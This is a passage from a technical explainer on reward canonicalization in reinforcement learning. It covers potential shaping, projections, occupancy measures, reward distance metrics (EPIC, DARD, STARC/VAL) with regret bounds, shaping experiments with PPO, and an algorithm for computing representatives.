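| Reference action: staying | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Orthogonal, equal weights | (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
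| Value subtraction, random policy | (−0.375, 0.375, −0.125, 0.125) | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Reference action: moving | (−2/3, 0, −1/3, 0) | −1.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

In every row, moving once and then staying in y is better than staying in x by 1, and moving at every step is better than staying in x by 1.33.

The proof doesn't use weights, orthogonality or transition probabilities, so the agreement holds in every environment with the same possible transitions and discount factor. It also holds for policies that remember the past or see only part of the state, because shaping changes each trajectory's return by an amount that depends only on where the trajectory starts. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* uses this to extend the 1999 theorem, which concerns policies over full states, to an agent that sees only the squares around it.

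A projection that removed only part of the shaping subspace would still rank policies correctly, but it would no longer give all members of a class the same output. Removing more than the shaping subspace is worse, because it can change how policies are ranked. Suppose a projection also sends to zero some reward F that isn't a shaping term. By the test for pure shaping, there are two endless trajectories from the same state with different returns under F. In an environment where the agent can choose between them, one is better under F, and the projection removes that difference.

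How much better one option is than another matters for agents that don't simply choose the best policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent, a common model of imperfect choice, takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q(s,a) is the expected return of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α controls how noisy the choices are. Shaping lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in s, so the probabilities don't change. With α = 1, an agent in x moves with probability 0.66 under all four representatives in the table. Doubling the reward would preserve the ranking of policies but raise that probability to 0.79.

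### A second proof from occupancy measures

A policy's expected return is the dot product η·R of its occupancy measure η and the reward function R. The policy and the environment determine η, so the reward affects the return only through this product.

Occupancy measures obey a conservation law. Every visit to a state s is either the start of the trajectory or follows a transition into s one step earlier. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s. Then

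(total of η out of s) = μ(s) + γ · (total of η into s).

As in the balance conditions, Gᵀ compares these two totals, so the law in matrix form is Gᵀη = −μ. Therefore, for any potential Φ, η·GΦ = −μ·Φ = −E[Φ(s₀)], which is the shift from the telescoping sum.

Now take two policies with the same start distribution and let d be the difference between their occupancy measures. The μ terms cancel, so Gᵀd = 0. The vector d is therefore orthogonal to every shaping term in the unweighted sense, and

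d·(R + GΦ) = d·R.

This is the agreement theorem again, since C(R) and D(R) differ only by a shaping term.

In the example, an agent that starts in x and stays there has the occupancy measure (2, 0, 0, 0). One that moves to y and stays there has (0, 1, 1, 0). The difference is d = (−2, 1, 1, 0), and d·R is R(xy) + R(yy) − 2R(xx), which is the number a that helped to identify a reward's class. The same comparison for an agent that starts in y gives b. Every other comparison is a combination of these two. For example, an agent that starts in x and moves at every step has the occupancy measure (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3), and its advantage over staying in x is (4/3)a + (2/3)b.

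Under equal weights, Gᵀd = 0 is also the condition for d, viewed as a reward, to be divergence-free. Under other weights, dividing each entry of d by its transition's weight gives a divergence-free reward X, and the policy comparison equals the weighted inner product ⟨R, X⟩. Since X is orthogonal to all shaping terms, only the divergence-free part of R contributes. The orthogonal projection therefore keeps only the part of a reward that can affect a policy comparison. An oblique projection keeps the same part but adds a shaping term.

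### What fixed dynamics add to the harmless rewards

So far a reward counted as harmless only if it made no difference in any environment with the given transitions. If the transition probabilities are known and will not change, more rewards are harmless. A policy's return then depends only on the expected reward of each state and action,

r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a)·R(s,a,s'),

where the sum runs over next states. S'-redistribution leaves these averages unchanged, so it can't affect any return.

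Adding a reward changes no comparison between policies in such an environment exactly when its average r(s,a) for each state and action has the form γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. The reward is then the sum of a shaping term and a reward whose average is zero for each state and action. This is the additive part of Skalse and Abate's result, quoted in the first section, and it assumes that the agent can reach every state. Skalse and colleagues delete any states it can't reach.

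The harmless rewards still form a linear subspace. Let S be the set of states and A the set of actions, and suppose that every action is available in every state. Requiring every average r(s,a) to be zero imposes |S||A| conditions on a reward. Allowing the averages to equal those of a shaping term removes |S| of these conditions, one for each value of Φ. This leaves |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) independent conditions, which is also the dimension of the space of rewards when we treat rewards that differ by a harmless reward as the same.

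The reduction can be large. If each of the five actions on the 10 by 10 grid could, with some probability, end in any square, a reward would have 100 · 5 · 100 = 50,000 entries. Removing the shaping terms would leave 49,900 dimensions, but only 400 dimensions matter when the dynamics are fixed. In the running example, where every outcome is certain, both counts are 2.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study what happens when an agent optimizes an imperfect proxy for the true reward. They arrive at the same dimension by analyzing the occupancy measures of policies. They write occupancy measures and rewards as vectors with one entry per state-action pair, and prove that the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies. The polytope lies in an affine subspace of dimension |S|(|A| − 1). In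 the running example, if the agent starts in x, the polytope is a triangle with corners (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3).

Their projection comes from the conservation law. Let A now denote the matrix with one row per state and one column per state and action, whose entry in row s' and column (s,a) is

[1 if s = s', otherwise 0] − γP(s'|s,a).

Occupancy measures satisfy Aη = μ, and the projection is

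M = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

This is the formula for P from the least-squares problem, with equal weights. Averaging the rows of G over next states gives one row per state and action, and A is the negative transpose of that averaged matrix. Karwowski and colleagues note that the rewards M removes are exactly the expected shaping terms. In the running example, M is the table of projected unit rewards given earlier.

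They also write a policy's return as η·MR, which with this matrix is true only up to a constant. The reward that gives 1 for every action is a shaping term, so M sends it to zero, although every policy in the example earns 2 under it. The constant arises because the affine subspace that contains the occupancy measures doesn't pass through the origin, and M projects onto the parallel subspace that does. The formula still gives the correct differences between returns, and therefore the correct rankings, so the error doesn't affect their result that two rewards order policies identically exactly when the angle between their projections is zero.

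The agreement theorem also holds for the larger subspace made up of shaping terms, S'-redistributions and their sums. Any two projections that remove exactly this subspace, as all the canonicalizations of Skalse and colleagues do, rank policies the same way in an environment with those dynamics.

### What happens when the dynamics change

The larger subspace depends on the transition probabilities. In the running example, consider the state-action reward (0, 1, −1, −2), which gives 0 for choosing to stay in x, 1 for choosing to move from x, −1 for choosing to stay in y and −2 for choosing to move from y. It is the shaping term of the potential Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2, so every policy has return 0 from x and −2 from y, and a projection for the original dynamics maps it to zero.

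Now suppose that moving from x always fails and leaves the agent in x. An agent that keeps choosing to move earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, while an agent that stays earns 0. The reward that made no difference before now favours repeatedly trying to move. Returns also change if moving fails only some of the time. If it fails with probability 0.1, the policy of moving to y and then staying there returns about 0.105 from x instead of 0.

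The problem comes from storing one number for the action, which already averages over the old outcomes, and not from potential shaping. The shaping term for a failed move, which starts and ends in x, is γΦ(x) − Φ(x) = 0, so a reward stored on transitions would be zero for that move. A projection on transitions stays safe under the new dynamics if the list of transitions includes the failed move from the start. This is a reason to remove only the shaping subspace when the agent may face other dynamics, even though removing the larger subspace gives a simpler reward for the current dynamics.

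In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that earlier analyses of inferring rewards from behaviour, which let the reward depend on the state alone or on the state and action, miss structure that appears once the reward may also depend on the next state. They also credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch with showing that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. The two versions of the example show how. If the agent can start in either state, the harmless rewards on states and actions form a plane in each version, and the two planes share only the constant rewards. Someone who knew all policy comparisons in both versions could therefore recover the reward up to a constant.

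Econometricians face the problem in counterfactuals, their term for predictions of how people would behave under a new policy. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people or firms that repeatedly choose among a few actions, with each choice affecting later options. Let x mean that a firm is outside a market and y that it is inside. Suppose the firm earns 0.2 per period while it stays outside, 1 per period while it stays inside, and nothing in a period when it enters or leaves. Its reward is then (0.2, 0, 1, 0). An analyst who uses the reference-action convention, with staying outside as the reference, gets (0, −0.3, 0.9, 0), which is in the same class and so leads to the same predicted behaviour.

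Whether this convention is harmless depends on the counterfactual:

- A fixed subsidy for entering adds the same amount to the same entry of both rewards. They still differ by a shaping term, so the predictions still agree.
- A 65 per cent tax on the reward for staying inside multiplies one entry by 0.35. Under the true reward, entering and staying is now worse than remaining outside by 0.05. Under the analyst's reward it is better by 0.015, so the analyst wrongly predicts entry.
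- A regulator starts to refuse 70 per cent of attempts to enter, and the firm's reward for an attempt doesn't depend on the outcome. The true reward gives about 0.46 for trying until it succeeds and 0.40 for remaining outside, so the firm keeps trying. The analyst's reward gives −0.05 and 0, so the analyst predicts that it stays out.

In the last two cases the analyst needs to know the outside earnings of 0.2, but can't infer them from the firm's behaviour under the old rules. The tax case goes wrong even though the tax doesn't alter the dynamics, because scaling one entry of a shaping term generally gives something that isn't a shaping term.

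### Discounting, endings and errors

A projection also has to use the agent's own discount factor. If the projection uses γ' and the agent uses γ, the term it removes is

γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ' − γ)Φ(s').

The bracket doesn't change how the agent ranks policies, but the last term adds or subtracts reward every time the agent arrives in s'. For example, the reward (0, 1, −1, −2) is pure shaping for a discount of 1/2. For an agent with γ = 0.9, staying in x returns 0, but moving to y and staying there returns 1 − 9 = −8. In general, a mismatch between γ' and γ can change the difference between two policies' returns by up to |γ' − γ|/(1 − γ) times the gap between the highest and lowest potential. With γ' = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, that is nine times the gap.

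A projection can change how policies rank if it gives terminal states their own potential. Suppose an agent in a single state can wait for a reward of 0 or quit for a reward of 1, and quitting ends the episode. With γ = 1/2, quitting is better than waiting forever by 1. If the terminal state has its own column in G, then G has two independent columns for two transitions, so every reward on those transitions is a shaping term. The projection then returns zero for both, which makes waiting and quitting equally good. If the terminal potential is fixed at zero instead, a projection with equal weights gives −0.4 for waiting and 0.2 for quitting. Waiting forever then returns −0.8, so quitting is still better by 1.

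Jenner and colleagues instead model the terminal state as a state with a self-loop. The same reward then projects to −1/3 for waiting, 1/6 for quitting and 1/6 for each step spent in the terminal state. These values are correct if the agent keeps collecting rewards in the terminal state. Most code ends the episode on reaching that state, which shrinks the advantage of quitting from 1 to 5/6. Time limits have a similar effect. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the leftover term from the first section can change a policy comparison by up to about 8 per cent of the largest potential.

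In an environment with infinitely many states, a projection can erase a real preference if its weights shrink too fast. On the line of integers where only the first step to the right earns 1, the potential Φ(n) = γ⁻ⁿ to the right of 0 reproduces this reward. If the weight of state n falls like γ³ⁿ, the weighted squares of the potential have a finite sum, since γ³ⁿ · γ⁻²ⁿ = γⁿ. The least-squares projection can then use this potential to remove the whole reward, which makes going left as good as going right. Weights that fall like γⁿ, as discounted visit counts do here, avoid this because the sum diverges. Requiring the potential to be bounded prevents it whatever the weights.

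The remaining source of disagreement is error in computing the representatives. If a computed representative differs from the exact one by at most ε on every transition, each policy's return is off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The errors for two policies can have opposite signs, so the difference between their returns can be off by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), and only an advantage smaller than that can reverse. Skalse and colleagues prove both steps while deriving their regret bounds. In the example, the bound is 4ε, and the error reaches it if the computed reward is ε too high for staying in x and ε too low for moving to y and for staying there. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 200ε, so an error of 0.01 per transition could reverse an advantage of almost 2.

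Many errors do much less damage than this. An error that is itself a shaping term doesn't change how policies are ranked, however large it is. If someone estimates the potential badly but adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) exactly as written, the output is still in the right class. It is not the canonical member, though, so two equivalent rewards may receive different outputs. An error made after that step, for example by a network trained to imitate the final reward, can change the ranking.

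Karwowski and colleagues give a test for a single comparison. Let θ be an angle of at most 90 degrees between the projections of a known reward R and an unknown one. Some reward within that angle prefers policy A to policy B exactly when

(return of B − return of A)/‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR‖,

where both returns are under R. The return advantage of B counts for less if the two policies behave very differently, because an error then has more transitions on which to act. For the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) and a start in x, a reward more than about 48 degrees away can prefer staying in x to settling in y. An angle of about 29 degrees is enough to reverse the smaller advantage of moving at every step over settling in y.

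### Equal rankings, different learning

An agent may still learn better from one of two equivalent rewards than from the other. Two canonical representatives differ by a shaping term, which redistributes reward over time. A learning algorithm responds to rewards step by step and may never find the policy that both rewards rank highest.

The difference disappears if the critic, a network that many algorithms train to estimate the value of each state, gives estimates that are lower by exactly Φ(s) under the shaped reward. These algorithms update the policy according to how much better or worse each step turned out than the critic had estimated, and that amount is then the same under both rewards. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ. In practice, the equivalence is approximate, because the critic has to learn the shifted values from the agent's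 observations and many implementations also rescale the rewards during training.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* measured the effect on two navigation tasks. The agent crosses a 9 by 9 grid to a goal in the opposite corner. The way is blocked by a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells in front of it and has no memory. All agents were trained for 3 million steps with PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small increments. There were 160 runs, ten for each condition, and the main comparisons and statistical tests were fixed before the runs began. Only the reward changed between conditions.

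Two of the conditions added exact shaping terms. One used the straight-line distance to the goal as the potential, and the other used the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which would be 1 for an agent that succeeded from the beginning of training:

| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
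|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

With lava, the shortest-path potential beat the plain task reward under both views, though the result was borderline for the larger view (p = 0.0499, against 0.007 for the smaller). Agents with the plain reward mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening, and the shortest-path potential points through it. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed, but agents trained with it died far more often early on. With the larger view, 53 per cent of their episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, against 23 per cent with the task reward alone and 29 per cent with the shortest-path potential. This fits the large immediate reward that shaping gives for a step into lava, described in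 the first section.

Shaping could also hurt learning. On the wall task with the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning slightly but clearly. With the shortest-path potential, seven of ten runs learned well, but the other three walked in loops and never learned. With so few runs, the average difference from the plain reward was not significant.

One explanation for the loops was that a negative potential gives the agent a small positive reward for standing still, since γΦ(s) − Φ(s) is then positive. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with about 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal. Adding 1 to the potential makes the reward for standing still negative and leaves the ranking almost unchanged, but two of ten runs still failed to learn, and the cause remains unknown.

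The study also tested a bonus for progress with no penalty for going back, like the cyclist's in the first section. Stepping back and forth between two squares can then earn about as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task. This failure comes from how the reward ranks policies, whereas the slow runs and loops in the table occurred under rewards that rank policies almost identically.

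The experiments covered two small tasks and one configuration of PPO, without tuning for each condition, so the numbers may not carry over to other algorithms. They also varied the potential by hand and didn't train any agent on a canonical reward. Still, switching projections changes the reward by the same kind of term the study varied, and a projection's potential comes from a least-squares fit or a convention, neither of which accounts for how easy the resulting reward is to learn from.

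## When do different projections measure the same distance between two rewards?

Two projections that remove exactly the shaping subspace always give representatives that rank policies the same way, but they can give different distances between the same two rewards. The choice of projection can even change which of two rewards is closer to a third. Distance depends on the lengths of the representatives and the angles between them, and both change with the shaping terms that each projection adds.

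### The angle between two representatives

Doubling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, so the usual method divides each representative by its length, which leaves only its direction. The cosine of the angle θ between two representatives is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The straight-line distance between the rescaled representatives is √(2 − 2 cos θ). EPIC's distance is half of this, so it runs from 0 for representatives that point the same way to 1 for opposite ones. EPIC computes this distance from the correlation between its canonical rewards, which equals the cosine because those rewards average zero.

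The angle between two rewards can depend on the projection. The reward (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 1 for each move from x to y, and (0, 0, 0, 1) gives 1 for each move back. The orthogonal projection with equal weights turns them into (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2, −0.4, 0.3). Their inner product is 0.2 and each has squared length 0.3, so the cosine is 0.667 and the angle is 48 degrees. Value subtraction under the random policy gives (−0.375, 0.375, −0.125, 0.125) and (−0.125, 0.125, −0.375, 0.375). Their inner product is 0.1875 and each has squared length 0.3125, so the cosine is 0.600 and the angle is 53 degrees. If the move from x to y has weight 4 in both the orthogonal projection and the angle, the cosine is about 0.713 and the angle is about 45 degrees.

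A third reward, (0, 1, 0, −0.8), pays 1 for moving from x to y and charges 0.8 for moving back. The table shows the cosine of each reward's angle with (0, 1, 0, 0), so a higher number means closer:

| Rule | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, equal weights | 0.667 | 0.616 |
| Orthogonal, weight 4 on xy | 0.713 | 0.664 |
| Value subtraction, random policy | 0.600 | 0.631 |
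| Reference action: moving | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Reference action: staying | 0 | 0.781 |

Under the orthogonal projection with equal weights, (0, 0, 0, 1) is closer to (0, 1, 0, 0) than (0, 1, 0, −0.8) is. Value subtraction with staying as the reference action reverses the order. The rewards (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are then already in canonical form and are nonzero on different transitions, so they are at right angles.

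### When the distances match exactly

Let C and D be two canonicalizations that remove exactly the shaping subspace. Each output X of C has one counterpart among the outputs of D, namely D(X), which is the member of the same class that D selects. The map from X to D(X) is linear and one-to-one. Suppose it multiplies every length by the same constant c, so that

‖D(X)‖ = c‖X‖ for every output X of C,

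where each side uses the norm that goes with its own rule. Then dividing by the lengths cancels c, and the rescaled distances are the same under both rules.

When lengths come from inner products, the condition is also necessary. Suppose the map preserves every angle, and let X and Y be perpendicular outputs of C with length 1. Then X + Y and X − Y are perpendicular, so D(X) + D(Y) and D(X) − D(Y) are too. Their inner product, ‖D(X)‖² − ‖D(Y)‖², is therefore zero, so D(X) and D(Y) have the same length. Applying this to every pair in a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the outputs of C shows that D scales them all by the same constant c.

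The condition is easy to check in the two-state example, where the coordinates a and b identify a class. The squared length of the representative is 0.3a² + 0.4ab + 0.3b² for the orthogonal projection with equal weights and 0.3125a² + 0.375ab + 0.3125b² for value subtraction under the random policy. Neither formula is a multiple of the other, so the angles differ.

Two rules can also select different rewards but measure the same distances. Suppose xx, xy, yy and yx have weights 4, 12, 6 and 3. The orthogonal projection then turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (−0.48, 0.12, −0.08, 0.32), whereas equal weights give (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2). But for every class, the squared length of the representative under these weights is exactly 4.8 times the squared length of the equal-weight representative, so every angle is the same. Since the four weights have three independent ratios and the three coefficients of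 the squared-length formula have only two, a family of weightings gives each set of angles.

Something similar works for oblique projections. If P is the orthogonal projection and C an oblique one, then 2P − C is another canonicalization. C adds a shaping term to the orthogonal representative and 2P − C subtracts the same term, so by Pythagoras the two results have equal length. In the example, if C is value subtraction, 2P − C sends (0, 1, 0, 0) to (−0.425, 0.225, −0.075, 0.275), which has the same squared length as the result of value subtraction, 0.3125.

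Different projections always measure the same distance between two rewards if only one dimension remains after projection. For example, in the environment where both actions lead from the first state to the second, the number r₁ − r₂ identifies each class. Rescaling keeps only the sign of this number, so the distance between two rewards depends only on the two signs under every projection.

When the condition fails, the map from X to D(X) stretches some directions more than others. Let k be the largest stretch divided by the smallest. If θ is the angle under C and θ' the angle under D, a standard inequality for linear maps says that

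tan(θ/2)/k ≤ tan(θ'/2) ≤ k · tan(θ/2).

In the example, k is about 1.12 for the orthogonal projection and value subtraction, and the pair of rewards (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) reaches the upper limit. Two distances can swap order only if the tangents of their half-angles differ by a factor of less than k², which is 1.25 here. The two distances that swapped have tangents of 0.447 and 0.487, which differ by a factor of about 1.09.

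### What a good distance should guarantee

If projections disagree about which rewards are close, we need an outside standard, and Skalse and colleagues use regret. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under R₁ and R₂. Suppose someone replaces π with another policy π' because R₂ rates π' at least as high. The loss under R₁ is J₁(π) − J₁(π'). Dividing this loss by the gap between the best and worst possible values of J₁ makes it independent of the scale of R₁. The worst-case regret is the largest value of this ratio over all such pairs of policies.

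A distance d is sound if worst-case regret is at most a constant U times d(R₁, R₂), so a small distance guarantees a small loss. It is complete if worst-case regret is at least a positive constant L times d(R₁, R₂), so a large distance means that some change of policy would cause a large loss. Completeness also requires d to be zero between any two rewards that each make all policies equally good.

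STARC metrics have both properties. Each one applies a linear canonicalization that removes shaping and S'-redistribution, divides the result by a norm, and measures distance with a norm or a metric within constant factors of one. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and the constants U and L depend on the environment.

The proof of soundness applies the previous section's bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) to the rescaled representatives, which bounds the loss in terms of the distance. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this bound by the length of R₁'s representative, so the proof must also show that this length is at most a constant times the gap between R₁'s best and worst returns. That gap is a norm on the representatives, because it is zero only when all policies tie, and then the representative is zero. The length is also a norm, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within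 constant factors of each other.

The proof of completeness uses the fact that the set of occupancy measures contains a small ball within its affine subspace. If two representatives point in different directions, the ball has two opposite points with the same value under R₂ but different values under R₁. The difference under R₁ grows with the angle between the representatives.

Any two sound and complete distances d and d* are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other. Worst-case regret is at least L·d and at most U*·d*, so d ≤ (U*/L)·d*, and swapping d and d* gives the other bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody can improve on STARC metrics without giving up one of their properties.

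This is true only up to constant factors. S'-redistribution changes nothing in the two-state example, so all five rules in the table of cosines define STARC metrics. They are all sound and complete, but they rank the same rewards differently. For example, equivalence only requires the value-subtraction distance to stay between 0.89 and 1.12 times the orthogonal-projection distance, so a reward that is 5 per cent farther away than another under one rule can be nearer under the other.

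Worst-case regret doesn't settle which order is right either, because it depends on where the agent starts. Measured under (0, 1, 0, 0), the worst-case regret of relying on each of the other two rewards is:

| Reward relied on | Start in x | Start in y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1, 0, −0.8) | 0.40 | 1.00 |

From x, staying in x and settling in y both return 0 under (0, 0, 0, 1), but under (0, 1, 0, 0) settling in y returns 1 more, out of a possible gap of 4/3, which gives the 0.75 in the first column. From y, staying in y is the best plan under (0, 1, 0, −0.8), but under (0, 1, 0, 0) it returns 0, the worst possible return. So value subtraction orders the two rewards correctly for an agent that starts in x, and the orthogonal projection does so for an agent that starts in y. No distance that ignores the start state can order them correctly for both agents.

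The constants can also become very large. At γ = 0.99, the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) for moving from x to y and the reward (0, 0, 0, 1) for moving back both make it optimal to alternate forever, and the agent earns almost the same under either. The worst-case regret between them is only about 0.02. Their cosine is 0.9999 under the orthogonal projection and 0.9998 under value subtraction, but they remain at right angles when staying is the reference action. The reference-action rule is still sound and complete, but its constant L can be at most about 0.014. The factor k between it and the orthogonal projection has grown from 2.2 to about 141, whereas k for value subtraction stays below √2.

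### Why EPIC fails the criterion

EPIC removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, so a reward can have a long EPIC representative even if all policies get nearly the same return under it. This breaks the step in the soundness proof that compares the length of a representative with the gap between the best and worst returns.

For example, suppose there are two states, x and y, and two actions, A and B, and every action leads to x or y with equal probability. A bonus N is 1 when A leads to x or B leads to y, and −1 otherwise. Let R₁ be N plus 0.1 for choosing A and minus 0.1 for choosing B, and let R₂ be N with the two small terms swapped. N averages zero for both actions, so every policy's average return depends only on the small terms. The best policy under R₁, always choosing A, is therefore the worst under R₂. But the rewards out of each state average zero, so EPIC with equal probabilities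 leaves both reward functions unchanged. Their cosine is 0.99/1.01, or 0.98, and their EPIC distance is 0.1 out of a maximum of 1. Shrinking the small terms from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the distance to 0.01, but the regret remains as large as possible. VAL (Value-Adjusted Levelling), which combines value subtraction with averaging over next states, removes N and leaves the two rewards pointing in opposite directions.

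The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that EPIC has its own regret bound, an upper bound on the performance difference between the policies that two rewards produce. That bound measures the loss relative to the size of the reward, not to the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. In the example with 0.1, R₁ has length 2.84, while its best and worst returns at γ = 1/2 differ by 0.4. A loss of 0.4 is small relative to the reward's length, even though it is the largest loss possible.

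EPIC is not complete either. Suppose one reward gives 1 when action A takes the agent from x back to x and 0.1 when it takes the agent from x to y. Another reward swaps these two numbers, and both give zero for all other transitions. In every environment with these states and actions, a policy's return under each reward is a positive constant times how often the policy uses A in x, so the two rewards rank policies identically. But when all states and actions are equally likely and γ = 1/2, their EPIC distance is 0.74, slightly more than the 0.71 between orthogonal rewards.

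These examples weigh less against EPIC if the dynamics may change. In the example with the bonus N, if both actions reliably led to x instead, both rewards would favour A by a wide margin, and the small EPIC distance would be a fair summary. Skalse and colleagues answer that one can use the transition probabilities of the environment where the agent will act, or sample from that environment. That requires knowing the environment at the time of the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for DARD.

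### A test in random environments

The theorems leave the constants open, so we need experiments to see how well a distance tracks regret in practice. Skalse and colleagues generated 192 of their random environments, with 32 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and typically about five likely successor states per action. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of rewards and moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps, so that the comparisons included similar rewards as well as unrelated ones. They compared 223 measures on the resulting 49,152 pairs.

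They computed the best policy for each reward and measured how much return would be lost under each reward by following the other's best policy. Regret was the average of the two losses, each divided by the gap between the best and worst returns. With the L2 norm for both rescaling and distance, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL.

VAL differs from EPIC in two ways, since it uses another potential and also removes S'-redistribution. The full results include rules that separate the two effects. One searches each shaping class for its smallest member, which for the L2 norm is the orthogonal projection. Another is plain value subtraction under the random policy, without the averaging over next states. The columns give the norm for rescaling and then the norm for the distance, and the weighted version weights each transition by its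 probability:

| Rule | L2, L2 | L2, weighted L2 | L1, L1 | L1, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No canonicalization | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.597 | 0.352 |
| Smallest member of the class | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.576 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.647 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.453 |
| Value subtraction | 0.782 | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.240 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.870 |

In the first column, removing shaping raises the correlation by 0.16. Switching among the three projections that remove only shaping changes it by 0.004. Removing S'-redistribution as well raises it by another 0.07. By the count in the previous section, removing only shaping leaves 4,064 dimensions here, of which 96 affect policy comparisons, so most of what an EPIC distance measures here is irrelevant to the agent.

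The norm can matter far more than the projection. Rescaling with L1 and measuring with L2 lowers the correlation for value subtraction from 0.782 to 0.240, but the correlation for VAL stays at 0.870. Weighting transitions by their probability helps value subtraction. Skalse and colleagues suggest this is because the weights set impossible transitions to zero, which has an effect similar to removing S'-redistribution. With L1 rescaling and a weighted L1 distance, value subtraction reaches 0.876, the highest correlation of any measure. Still, eight of the ten best measures use VAL, and VAL does better than EPIC for 40 of the 42 combinations of norms.

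The orthogonal projection and EPIC may nearly tie partly because of how the rewards were generated. The two rules differ in the averages they subtract. Each state has 128 transitions in the reward table, and the average of 128 independent random numbers is typically only about 9 per cent as large as the standard deviation of one, so the two outputs can hardly differ. The rules could differ more on rewards with more structure, such as a goal with penalties along the way, or in environments with few transitions per state.

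The experiment also covered only small environments and only the regret of optimal policies, whereas soundness and completeness concern every pair of policies. In the two-state example, moving at every step is the best policy under both (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so the regret between their optimal policies is zero, but the worst-case regret is 0.75. Skalse and colleagues call their experiments indicative rather than conclusive about which STARC metric works best. They also tested one STARC metric in a continuous environment, where they had to estimate the distances from samples.

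### Later tests

Nyanhongo and colleagues describe the advantage of VAL and value subtraction over EPIC and DARD as marginal, and leave both out of their own experiments because computing a value function can take about as much computation as learning a policy. If the correlations are ordinary linear ones, the gain is more than marginal, since going from 0.778 to 0.856 reduces the unexplained variation in regret from about 39 to 27 per cent. The objection about computation is stronger, because comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid training agents.

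One paper tested EPIC and DARD on a practical task, identifying an agent from its reward function. It used several reward functions for each agent, some written by hand and others inferred from the agent's behaviour, and labelled each new reward function by the labels of its nearest neighbours. The tests covered four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including grid worlds, the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. EPIC was more accurate than a correlation without canonicalization in 27 of the 28 cases, and by 2.6 percentage points on average over all 28. EPIC and DARD performed almost equally, with EPIC ahead in 16 cases and DARD in 12, and average accuracies within 0.2 points of each other. As in the random environments, canonicalizing at all made more difference than the choice between these two rules. But the distances came from limited samples, so the accuracies reflect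 each rule's sampling error as well as its quality.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applied EPIC to iterative reward design, where someone might hope to skip training. In this process, a language model writes a reward function as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. The study measured the EPIC distance from the best reward of each round to the task's reference reward, for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks and four simulated movement tasks, with ten seeds and five rounds each. On the robot-arm tasks, the distances averaged about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the written rewards resembled the reference.

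However, a smaller distance was not associated with a better score. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, though it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on single tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, and rose in 10.

This result doesn't contradict the regret bounds, because they concern the return of optimal policies. A score after a million training steps depends on how easily the agent learns from the reward, and shaping, which canonicalization removes, can change that a great deal. The study also took its transitions from a competent policy, so the distance barely reflects the rewards in states where an agent spends most of its time early in training.

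## How is the projection computed from samples or in large environments?

Comparing two rewards requires a representative of each. With finitely many states, solving the normal equations gives each representative exactly. The equation for a state involves only that state, its possible successors and the states that can lead to it.

1. Start with a matrix L that has one row and one column per state, and a vector b with one entry per state. Set both to zero.
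2. For each transition from s to s' with weight w and reward r, add w to L(s,s) and γ²w to L(s',s'), and subtract γw from both L(s,s') and L(s',s). Subtract wr from b(s) and add γwr to b(s').
3. Solve LΦ = b.
4. Subtract γΦ(s') − Φ(s) from the reward of each transition.

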